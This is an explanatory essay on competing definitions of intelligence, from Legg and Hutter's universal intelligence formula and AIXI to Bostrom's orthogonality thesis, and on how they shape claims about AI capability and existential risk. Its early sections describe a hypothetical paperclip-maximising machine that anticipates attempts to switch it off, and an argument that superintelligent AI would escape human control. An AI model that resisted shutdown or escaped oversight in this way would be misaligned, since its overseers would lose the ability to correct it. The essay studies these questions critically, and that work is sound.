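# Definitions of intelligence and the values they carry into claims about AI capability and risk

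## The dispute and the terms it uses

A definition of intelligence states what a person, an animal or a machine must be able to do, or must be like, to count as intelligent. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have written many such definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than seventy when they composed their own in 2007, as the philosophers Müller and Cannon note in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). The choice of definition matters in two debates about artificial intelligence (AI). One is about capability claims, which state that an AI system can do something, or can do it as well as some standard of comparison. The other is about whether a machine much more intelligent than any human would threaten humanity.

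One view defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals, so a machine with any amount of it could have any goal. Another counts knowing what is worth wanting as part of intelligence, so a superintelligent machine looks safe by definition. Critics of both views reply that every definition of intelligence, even one that looks purely technical, rests on somebody's values.

### The paperclip maker

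The standard example comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which asks readers to imagine an AI with one fundamental goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or maximising the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can reach. Suppose someone builds the paperclip machine and it is superhumanly good at its job. It forecasts steel prices, negotiates with suppliers, designs better presses, improves its own software and anticipates attempts to switch it off. Is this machine intelligent if it never examines whether the world needs more paperclips?

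Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and by that definition the machine is extremely intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence includes the ability to reconsider one's goals will hesitate to call it intelligent, and someone who thinks it includes moral insight will refuse. They could still agree on every fact about the machine, including every order it will place and every factory it will build, because the choice of definition doesn't change what it does. Bostrom similarly says that a system may fail moral and prudential standards and still be very powerful.

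The disagreement over definitions matters because people who hear that AI is becoming more intelligent draw conclusions about what it will be able to do, what goals it will have, and how much respect or fear it deserves. Whether some of those conclusions follow depends on which definition of intelligence is used.

### The standard argument for existential risk

The best-known piece of reasoning of this kind concludes that AI could bring about human extinction. Müller and Cannon reconstruct it from the writings of Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. In slightly simplified form it has two premises:

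1. Superintelligent AI is feasible, and it would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". An argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965 supports the first premise. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how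 to control it. The first premise is, in effect, that no one can count on the machine being that docile.

Losing control of a superintelligence would not by itself be a disaster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expects superintelligent machines, and looks forward to them. If a superintelligence reliably did the right thing, people would have little to fear from being unable to stop it. The second premise, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, gives a reason to doubt that it would. If intelligence places no limit on goals, a machine beyond human control may have goals that put it in conflict with people. The two premises do not establish how likely this is, and a reader could accept both while thinking the danger small.

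### Two meanings of "broad"

A definition of intelligence can be broad in two senses, and the paperclip maker has much of one kind of breadth and none of the other.

A definition of intelligence may require generality, or breadth across tasks and environments. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". A chess program does badly by that standard however well it plays, because, as Müller and Cannon observe, it has no information about the rest of the world, not even what the pieces look like. The paperclip maker, which handles metallurgy, contract law and software with ease, does very well.

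A definition may also be broad because it includes more faculties. It may require the ability to judge goals as well as the ability to find means to them. An agent with this ability can notice that a goal is pointless, or that it conflicts with a more important one, and give it up. Müller and Cannon use "general intelligence" for human-like intelligence that includes this ability, and "instrumental intelligence" for skill in finding means to given goals. In their terms, the paperclip maker has vast instrumental intelligence but no general intelligence. A person with little schooling and few skills who doubts whether money is worth a life's work has the ability that the machine lacks. These terms can be confusing because "general" in "artificial general intelligence" normally refers to breadth across tasks.

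Whether the two kinds of breadth can remain separate at the highest levels is disputed. If ethics is one of Bostrom's "domains of interest", a machine that exceeds humans in virtually all of them will probably reason better than they do about what to aim at, so enough breadth across tasks will bring the extra faculty with it. But reasoning well about ethics may be different from acting on the conclusions, in which case the machine could pass any exam in moral philosophy and still pursue a goal such as making paperclips.

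### Three ways for values to enter

Critics often call definitions of intelligence value-laden. Müller and Cannon mention this charge, citing a 2020 paper by Stephen Cave, but set it aside because their complaint is about logic. The charge can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Saying that a definition of intelligence carries values can mean that the word "intelligent" expresses approval. Most parents would rather hear that their child is intelligent than that the child is good at getting its own way, even when both describe the same behavior. Calling a machine intelligent gives it some of the respect that goes with the word.

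Saying that a definition of intelligence carries values can mean that someone's values decide which tasks count and how much. The phrase "domains of interest", for example, doesn't specify whose interest. Similarly, sports officials chose the decathlon's ten events and its points table, and a different choice would produce different champions. An athlete's score under that table is still a matter of fact, and it isn't evidence of what the athlete wants from life.

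Or it can mean that the definition implies something about what an intelligent agent will want. If intelligence includes a settled disposition to act on sound moral judgement, then an intelligent agent has, by definition, goals that are good to some degree. Bostrom deliberately defined intelligence in a way that does not imply this.

Critics and defenders of a definition of intelligence can easily end up arguing about different questions. A critic can show that a test of machine intelligence reflects its designers' priorities without showing that a machine with a high score will share those priorities, or any human priorities. Even if a defender shows that a definition leaves an agent's goals open, the choice of tasks may not be neutral, and the word "intelligence" may still sound like praise. The later sections use these distinctions, and the two senses of "broad", to examine each definition.

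### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers distinguish thin concepts, such as good and wrong, which evaluate a thing and say little else about it, from thick concepts, which both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of selfishness. Someone who calls an act selfish marks it as bad in some respect and also describes the agent as having given herself a certain priority over other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses the example of courage, since someone who calls Jane courageous praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk.

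Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985, though R. M. Hare had drawn much the same contrast in 1952. Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". They typically give people reasons to act, and they apply correctly only if certain facts hold. Philosophers still disagree about whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning or merely accompanies the word in ordinary use, as a tone of voice might.

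Philosophers dispute whether "intelligent" is a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. The Internet Encyclopedia's examples of thick concepts include wise and brilliant, which are close in meaning. If "intelligent" is thick, a careful writer can remove the approval by announcing a purely descriptive sense, but only if approval accompanies the word without being part of its meaning. Otherwise, the writer is using the word for a different concept. Bostrom shows some awareness of the problem when he chooses "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept.

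### Stipulative and persuasive definitions

Anyone may give a word a new meaning for the purposes of a discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls this a stipulative definition and illustrates it with an invented word, "raimex", which means a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are therefore rational by definition. A stipulative definition does not have to match earlier usage, so a dictionary cannot refute it. A descriptive definition does aim to match usage, and a bad fit counts against it. Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for a definition between these two, which keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. Most technical definitions of intelligence are probably explications. The people who propose them want them to agree with the clear cases, such as a person being more intelligent than a thermostat, and feel free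 to decide the unclear ones to suit a purpose.

Words that already carry praise or blame need more care. The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson explained why in "Persuasive Definitions" (*Mind*, 1938). A persuasive definition "gives a new conceptual meaning to a familiar word" (quoted in Aberdein 1997, *Persuasive Definition*) but leaves the word's emotional charge more or less intact, with the aim, conscious or not, of redirecting people's attitudes. Readers can accept this analysis without sharing Stevenson's theory of ethics, on which moral judgements express feelings and do not state facts. As Oya (2021) points out in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson*, which introduces a Spanish translation of the paper, the analysis requires only that a word's evaluative charge can survive a change in what the word describes.

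Stevenson's main example is an imaginary community in which "cultured" at first means widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admire those qualities, so the word becomes a compliment, and its meaning grows vague as they apply it to others. Then someone who thinks little of mere reading insists that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity, though nobody had used the word in quite that way before. If the proposal succeeds, sensitive people gain the admiration that well-read people used to enjoy. Stevenson regarded the words "real" and "true" as frequent signs of this kind of redefinition.

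Some arguments about AI redefine intelligence to deny a machine praise, as in "True intelligence includes compassion, so the paperclip maker is merely cunning." Others redefine it to praise the machine, as when a company defines intelligence as a high score on certain tests and then advertises its product as more intelligent than the customer. Neither redefinition gives a reason to expect the machine to behave differently.

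Richard Robinson called persuasive definition "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", because listeners change their value judgements while believing that they are correcting their knowledge of the facts. *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein, 2022) contrasts this with Douglas Walton's view that a persuasive definition is a kind of argument, open to challenge like any other. Stevenson did not condemn the practice outright either. Aberdein proposes a workable test: the speaker must make the theory behind the new definition plain and justify the change, which in serious argument includes explaining why the new sense should attach to the old word rather than a new one. It is fair to ask this of everyone in the AI debate. Instead of "intelligence", a writer who means only skill in choosing how to reach a goal could say "optimisation power", and a writer who means skill joined to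 good ends could say "wisdom".

Long-established definitions are also subject to the test. In another of Stevenson's examples, two people discuss a mutual friend. One says that the friend lacks culture, citing a patchy education. The other praises the friend's imagination and originality and calls these a deeper culture. Stevenson finds a persuasive definition only in the second speaker's remarks. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, objects that the first speaker uses the traditional definition to deny that the friend is cultured, just as the second uses a new one to affirm it.

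### Equivocation, begging the question and the limits of stipulation

An argument equivocates when a word changes its meaning between one step and the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a familiar example. Death is the end of life, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means termination when applied to death and purpose when applied to happiness. A crude version about AI would be that intelligence gave human beings command of the planet, and a chess program is more intelligent than any human being, so a chess program will take command of the planet. "Intelligence" includes language, tools and cooperation in the first premise but means skill at a single game in the second. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for existential risk equivocates in a subtler way.

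Begging the question is a different fault, in which an arguer assumes the point in dispute. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but some people deny that capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder has begged the question. The fault is easy to miss because the conclusion follows from the premises. "An intelligent machine would see that paperclips are not worth a human life, so superintelligence is no threat" begs the question if the speaker has simply defined "intelligent" to include moral insight. So does "intelligence concerns only means, so no amount of it will make a machine care about us", at least as a reply to someone who believes that good reasoning extends to ends.

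In both cases the definition is legitimate, but the speaker draws the wrong conclusion from it. If a writer stipulates that nothing counts as intelligent unless it acts well, then every superintelligent machine acts well by definition, just as raimexes are rational by definition. This does not tell us which machines people will build. The paperclip maker would no longer count as intelligent, but it would still have its factories. If a writer instead defines intelligence as skill in choosing means, the definition places no restriction on a machine's goals, but the methods engineers use to produce skilful machines still might.

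## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The best-known definition of intelligence as goal achievement is Legg and Hutter's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) also expresses this definition as a formula. The formula makes every assumption explicit, so readers can check it for value judgements they might miss in the verbal definition.

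### From seventy definitions to one

Legg and Hutter had collected their seventy-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, published earlier in 2007. Three features kept recurring: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their one-line definition combines these features. It leaves out learning, planning and abstract thought because Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and a machine might achieve the same effect through abilities that humans lack.

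Some of the collected definitions contain explicit value judgements, which the one-line definition leaves out. Gardner defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings". Stoddard listed "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. Burt, by contrast, called intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral". The one-line definition is closer to Burt's, because it applies whether or not anybody values the goal.

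The survey is weaker support for this than it may seem. Legg and Hutter based their formula on ten definitions they had chosen because they shared a perspective, including Sternberg's "successful intelligence", skill at attaining whatever one wants in life. Many definitions do centre on success, but seventy experts did not independently agree on it. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct, and they recommend theirs, an explication in Carnap's sense, as concise, precise and general.

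### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An agent can be a computer program or a person pressing keys. An environment, written μ, likewise assigns a probability to each possible next signal the agent receives, given the history so far. Every signal consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1.

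Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In each round the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. The coins are the environment, the guesses are actions and the fallen coins are observations. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

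A tester can explain the goal of a task to a person but not to a dog, and cannot assume that every machine understands language. The formula therefore uses rewards to convey the goal, just as trainers teach dogs by rewarding the right behavior. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward differs from one environment to the next.

Rewards also arrive over time, which makes agents harder to compare. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for eighty rounds as it experiments and then earns 1.0 in every round. After a hundred rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after a thousand the experimenter leads by 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much one cares about the near future. Researchers usually express this as a discount rate, but Legg and Hutter wanted a definition with no adjustable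 setting, so they allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The agent's score in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, so it lies between 0 and 1.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

Legg and Hutter combine an agent's scores in different environments into one number. They include every environment that a computer could simulate and that meets the limit on rewards. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and the formula gives simpler ones more weight.

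Legg and Hutter want a measure of intelligence under which an agent will do well, on average, if it follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone taking an intelligence test may have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent in an unfamiliar environment is in a similar position, since many hypotheses about its surroundings fit what it has seen.

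They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Program length depends on the computer, so the definition requires a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. An environment's complexity is, in effect, the length of the shortest program that simulates it on that machine.

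Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K(μ) has weight 2^(−K(μ)). The whole formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the environment gets more complex.

Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because no program can work out K for every input. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition and leave practical tests, which would sample environments, for later work. They can still compare simple agents by reasoning about how each would perform. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions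 have brought rewards scores higher than both, and a learner that remembers more history or plans further ahead does better still. They note that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they leave open whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### Where a value could enter

Expressing goals as rewards carries no ethical content. If two programs of equal length simulate a hospital, one rewarding recoveries and the other deaths, the formula gives them equal weight, and a top-scoring agent would do well in both. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that putting the rewards in the environment is a modelling convention. The universe doesn't give out rewards, and a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world. They include that system in the environment for convenience, and keep it out of the agent because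 an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

This convention has a drawback. An agent loses points if it declines to pursue a reward that it judges not worth having. The paperclip maker would likewise score badly in most environments, despite its factories, if it cared only about paperclips and ignored the reward signal. The one-line definition seems to measure how well an agent achieves its own goals, whereas the formula measures only how well it achieves the goals it is given. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits the one-line definition better than it fits the formula.

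Counting more reward as better has consequences, discussed below, even though it looks like a mere convention. The limit on total reward involves a more substantial but less obvious choice. Patience still affects the score, but each environment's schedule of rewards now determines how much, and the weights determine how much each schedule counts.

The preference for simple environments expresses a value about good reasoning, not good conduct. It is so strong that an environment that takes twenty more bits to describe than another counts about a millionth as much. Complex environments are more numerous, but the weights have a finite sum, so all the environments beyond some length together add almost nothing to the score. Most of what people want from an intelligent machine, such as running a clinic or drafting a law, would presumably take a long program to simulate. A high score could therefore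 come mainly from tasks that nobody cares about. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The agent only sends and receives signals, and its body, including any arms, wheels or cameras, counts as part of the environment μ. This is another convention, and a sensible one, because it keeps strength from being counted as intelligence.

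Legg and Hutter's measure does not take into account how much computing power a system uses. Several of the collected definitions, including those of Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Pei Wang, require an intelligent system to cope with limited resources. Legg and Hutter object that people do not normally judge intelligence this way. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They are also untroubled by the criticism that their measure ignores consciousness and emotion, which matter to them only so far as they affect performance. "Our goal is to build powerful and flexible machines," they write. This engineering goal explains most of their choices in the formula better than any moral outlook would.

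### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The choice of reference machine is harder to defend as a harmless convention. Take a world with only two environments and two agents. On one reference machine, environment 1 has complexity 3 and environment 2 has complexity 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2. Agent B scores 0.2 and 1.0. Then

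- Υ(A) = 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116
- Υ(B) = 0.2/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.056

and A is about twice as intelligent as B. Now use a different reference machine, on which environment 1 takes five bits and environment 2 takes three. The agents behave exactly as before.

| | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Υ when K is 3 and 5 | Υ when K is 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
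| Agent B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

B is now about three times as intelligent as A.

A theorem limits how much switching machines can change the weights. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Switching machines can therefore lengthen the shortest description of an environment by no more than the length of the interpreter. Legg and Hutter expect that length to be small for reasonable machines. But *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which develops an intelligence test from the same mathematics, points out that the possible change in the weights grows exponentially with that length. An interpreter of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, allows a weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or roughly a million trillion trillion. The limit is therefore too loose to guarantee that two agents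 keep the same ranking when the machine changes.

In their list of the measure's virtues, Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". Earlier in the same list, they admit that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, and that this problem has no elegant solution. Eight years later, work that Hutter co-wrote showed how bad the problem could get.

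### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

AIXI is Hutter's theoretical ideal agent. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity as in the formula. After each signal, it adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted the history. It then considers every possible course of future interaction and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because it requires computing K and an unlimited search. Legg and Hutter use it to mark the top of their scale, since by construction no agent has a higher Υ.

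That is true only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed what can happen when they differ. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how much initial weight each environment gets, and a choice qualifies as universal so long as every computable environment gets some. Leike and Hutter exploit this freedom to build what they call a dogmatic prior:

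1. Pick any computable policy, however foolish. "Do nothing" will serve.
2. Define a special environment that behaves like an ordinary weighted mixture of all environments for as long as the agent follows the policy. From the first departure onwards, it pays a reward of 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Give the special environment a weight of 1/2, and give the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is a legitimate universal prior.
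4. Run AIXI with this prior. While it follows the policy, the special environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same signals, so no observation can tell them apart. With ε at 0.01, AIXI goes on assigning a probability of about 99% to the hypothesis that disobedience leads to hell.
5. Compare the options. Departing from the policy has an expected value below 0.01, even if everything outside hell is perfect. If obedience promises more than 0.01, AIXI obeys.

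AIXI could discover its mistake only by disobeying once, but it calculates that disobeying would be worse. The problem is more serious for agents than for predictors because an agent's actions help determine what data it sees. A program that only predicts a sequence keeps receiving data whatever it guesses, and those data correct a bad starting point after a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter describe a prediction game in which a dogmatic AIXI gets only a third of the binary digits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin.

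An agent's score on this measure depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. For any machine used for scoring, there is a version of AIXI, built with a different machine, that scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter also show that a fixed version of AIXI can score badly if the scoring machine is changed. They put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and many simpler agents score close to 1. Conversely, for any computable policy there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Even an agent that does nothing can therefore be rated almost maximally intelligent without any change in its abilities, because the weights can be chosen so that no other agent can do much better.

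Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" without some further restriction on the reference machine. This seems right mathematically, and it contradicts the 2007 claim. The theorems prove only that bad machines exist, so it remains open how often a sensible choice of machine would go wrong. Still, a claim that one AI system has more universal intelligence than another is incomplete without a named reference machine.

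The choice of universal computer is not an ethical judgment in itself, but it can reflect the chooser's priorities. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the dependence on this choice may be a feature, since there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone interested in chess could use a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs, and someone who cared about nursing could do the same for nursing. The reference machine then determines how much each environment counts toward the total score, much as the decathlon's points table does for each event.

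### Natural machines and stable rankings

To rule out contrived reference machines, Legg and Hutter propose limiting the machine's complexity. They expect switching between simple machines to make little difference to very capable agents, and report that the order of their simple examples is not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine. Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, using a kind of average over all universal computers, but found that the required average does not exist. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if there are short interpreters in both directions between it and some ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the ordinary machine. Their own figures suggest that the rule might also admit some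 dogmatic machines. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. Imitating the dogmatic machine takes a description of the ordinary machine, of ε and of the favoured policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

Recent work has not closed the gap. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is that any class of machines with special advantages for prediction would have to rule out arbitrary weights. *Artificiality's First Exam* observes that a large language model can work as a reference machine if its output is made deterministic, and this would at least be a machine people use. But the things people write about would presumably have short descriptions in a model trained on human writing, so human interests would directly affect the weights.

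The reply about stable rankings depends on the reply about natural machines. If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, no choice of weights could reverse their order. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when all computable environments count. For any policy, and any rival that beats it somewhere, they construct an environment in which the policy earns more reward than the rival. So even the random agent beats the table-keeping learner in some environments, and would rank above it if those environments had enough weight. The order that Legg and Hutter describe is plausible on ordinary machines because those machines give such perverse environments little weight, but that assumption needs a defence. For highly capable agents, Legg and Hutter expect a stable ranking but do not prove it.

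*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents without weighting environments. It treats environments as voters in an election over which of two agents is more intelligent, and each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. With infinitely many voters, a mathematical device called a free ultrafilter can settle every such election without letting any one environment decide them all. A single environment would be an inadequate test, because any agent's reward there can be matched by another agent that blindly replays the same actions. But there are many free ultrafilters, different ones can give different winners, and nobody can exhibit a concrete example of one. The method therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of an ultrafilter rather than a machine.

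### The sign of reward

In the 2007 formula, rewards range from 0 to 1, so the worst an agent can do is earn nothing. Alexander and Hutter extend the range to −1 to include punishments. They define an agent's dual, which behaves as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. If an agent is very good at earning rewards, its dual is equally good at getting punished.

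Whether the dual's score is the negative of the agent's, as seems natural, again depends on the reference machine. On some machines an environment takes fewer bits to describe than its mirror image, in which all the rewards change sign. Alexander and Hutter show how to repair any such machine by requiring every program to begin with a keyword, POS or NEG, that determines whether its rewards keep their sign or have it reversed. An environment and its mirror image then have programs of equal length, and the scores become symmetrical about zero. They describe this as removing a bias, since researchers in a parallel universe could have adopted the opposite convention for rewards and done equally valid work.

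With this repair, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, because whatever it gains by luck in one environment it loses in the mirror image. The do-nothing agent, which Leike and Hutter could place next to the top of the scale, now scores at the midpoint. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds that the two requirements are equivalent. If every agent that is its own dual scores 0, then every agent and its dual have opposite scores. Symmetry is a principled restriction that excludes some absurd results, but it does not single out one reference machine. The keyword trick works on any machine, including badly skewed ones, and the ranking in the example with agents A and B could still be reversed.

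Negative scores also bring back the question of whose goals count. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test must know the answers about as well as someone who gets them all right. Alexander and Hutter consider using the absolute value of Υ, so that an agent with a large negative score would count as highly intelligent, on the charitable assumption that it wants punishment. This would agree better with the orthogonality thesis. They don't choose between the two measures, saying that the signed score measures performance and the absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme. Someone buying an agent would want to know the sign of its score, but on some symmetric reference machines no program can determine the sign for every agent.

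Alexander argues that once environments can give negative rewards, how we compare agents should also depend on how risk-averse we are. An agent that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot may rank above or below a cautious one. The formula uses expected reward, which amounts to being neutral about risk. That may be reasonable, but a hospital and a hedge fund could reasonably take different attitudes to risk.

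### Software, hardware and the judge

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues more broadly that claims about the intelligence of software alone are pointless. Bennett describes an AI system's success as depending on f3(f2(f1)), where f1 is the software, f2 is the hardware that interprets the software and turns it into behavior, and f3 is the environment, including the person who decides whether the system has done its job. A change to f2 or f3 can turn success into failure while the software stays the same.

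Bennett calls the error computational dualism. Descartes thought the pineal gland connected mind and body, and Bennett accuses AI researchers of replacing the gland with a Turing machine. The charge of being "highly subjective" covers Legg and Hutter as well as the AI researcher François Chollet, whose measure of skill acquisition also uses Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, had already concluded that AI will be safer but more limited than theories of software superintelligence suggest.

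This objection is strong against AIXI but weaker against the formula. AIXI's choices depend on how short various programs are on some interpreter, and Leike and Hutter proved that the wrong interpreter can make it perform badly. The π in the formula, however, is the agent's pattern of responses to signals, whether the agent is a program or a person at a keyboard. If a change of hardware changes those responses, the result is a different π with its own score. Bennett's objection still applies to K, because the weights depend on an interpreter that has no connection with the agent, its body or its world.

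Bennett proposes defining intelligence as adaptability and rating software, body and environment together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. This comparison requires no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked, probably including agents A and B, each of which is better in a different environment. Bennett treats a system's purpose as what it does, and so gives up the separation of intelligence from goals that the orthogonality thesis depends on. Bennett also disputes the role of simplicity. In Bennett's view, simplicity is a property of a hypothesis's form, and a system generalises better by choosing the hypothesis that constrains its behavior least while still meeting the requirements. In experiments with binary arithmetic, this rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over a preference for simplicity.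 Binary arithmetic is a narrow test, but the result is some evidence that Occam's razor, as Legg and Hutter use it, is not the only reasonable guide.

### Competence, power and intelligence

Other critics think the definition describes something real but gives it the wrong name. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and being told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel says that by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate, and notes that physicists have plenty of abstract intelligence but do not run the world.

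This is a fair criticism of the definition in words, at least if "ability" means what a person can in fact bring about. It applies less to the formula, which scores every agent across the same environments from the same starting points. Stalin's score would therefore include worlds in which he began as a clerk or a castaway. He would not hold office in all of these worlds, but he would keep any talent for winning trust, which would raise his score wherever trust brought reward. A commenter on Patel's essay replies that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. If so, the gap between intelligence and power that Patel sees among individual people may be weak evidence about machines.

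*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, a forum post, proposes the term "general competence" for what Legg and Hutter define. If an agent loses its legs, it can achieve fewer goals in most environments, yet few people would say that it had become less intelligent. The post divides competence into components such as sensors, limbs, processing speed, stored understanding and the ability to form new understanding, and keeps the word "intelligence" for the last. The legs example, like the Stalin example, works better against the verbal definition than against the formula, which treats legs as part of the environment. But the distinction between stored and new understanding applies to both. An agent that started with the right response to everything would have a very high Υ without learning anything. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying that they would not care if a high-scoring agent turned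 out to be a gigantic look-up table, since it would still solve a huge range of problems.

A commenter on the post imagines the opposite case, a system that forms highly accurate beliefs about the world but has neither the desire nor the ability to change anything. Many people would call it intelligent, but on a symmetric reference machine it would score 0, the same as a stone, because its actions do not depend on its rewards. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set such intelligence aside as unobservable and of no practical consequence. Someone who wants to predict what a machine will do can reasonably agree with them, but a scientist who has a use for a system that understands without acting would choose a different measure.

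## Intelligence as skill in choosing means

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on goals that come from its environment. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His definition applies to an agent that already has goals, and concerns only how well it chooses means to them. The orthogonality thesis, the second premise of the standard argument for existential risk, uses "intelligence" in this sense.

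### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. Each point stands for a logically possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

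The case for the thesis includes a warning against judging all minds by human ones. Bostrom writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, though they seem vastly different, have nearly identical brains and are close together in the space of all possible minds. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adds a counting argument. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and one exception is enough to refute a claim that no mind could want a particular thing. Yudkowsky admits that the same argument works for any property of minds, so it is more a reason for caution than a proof.

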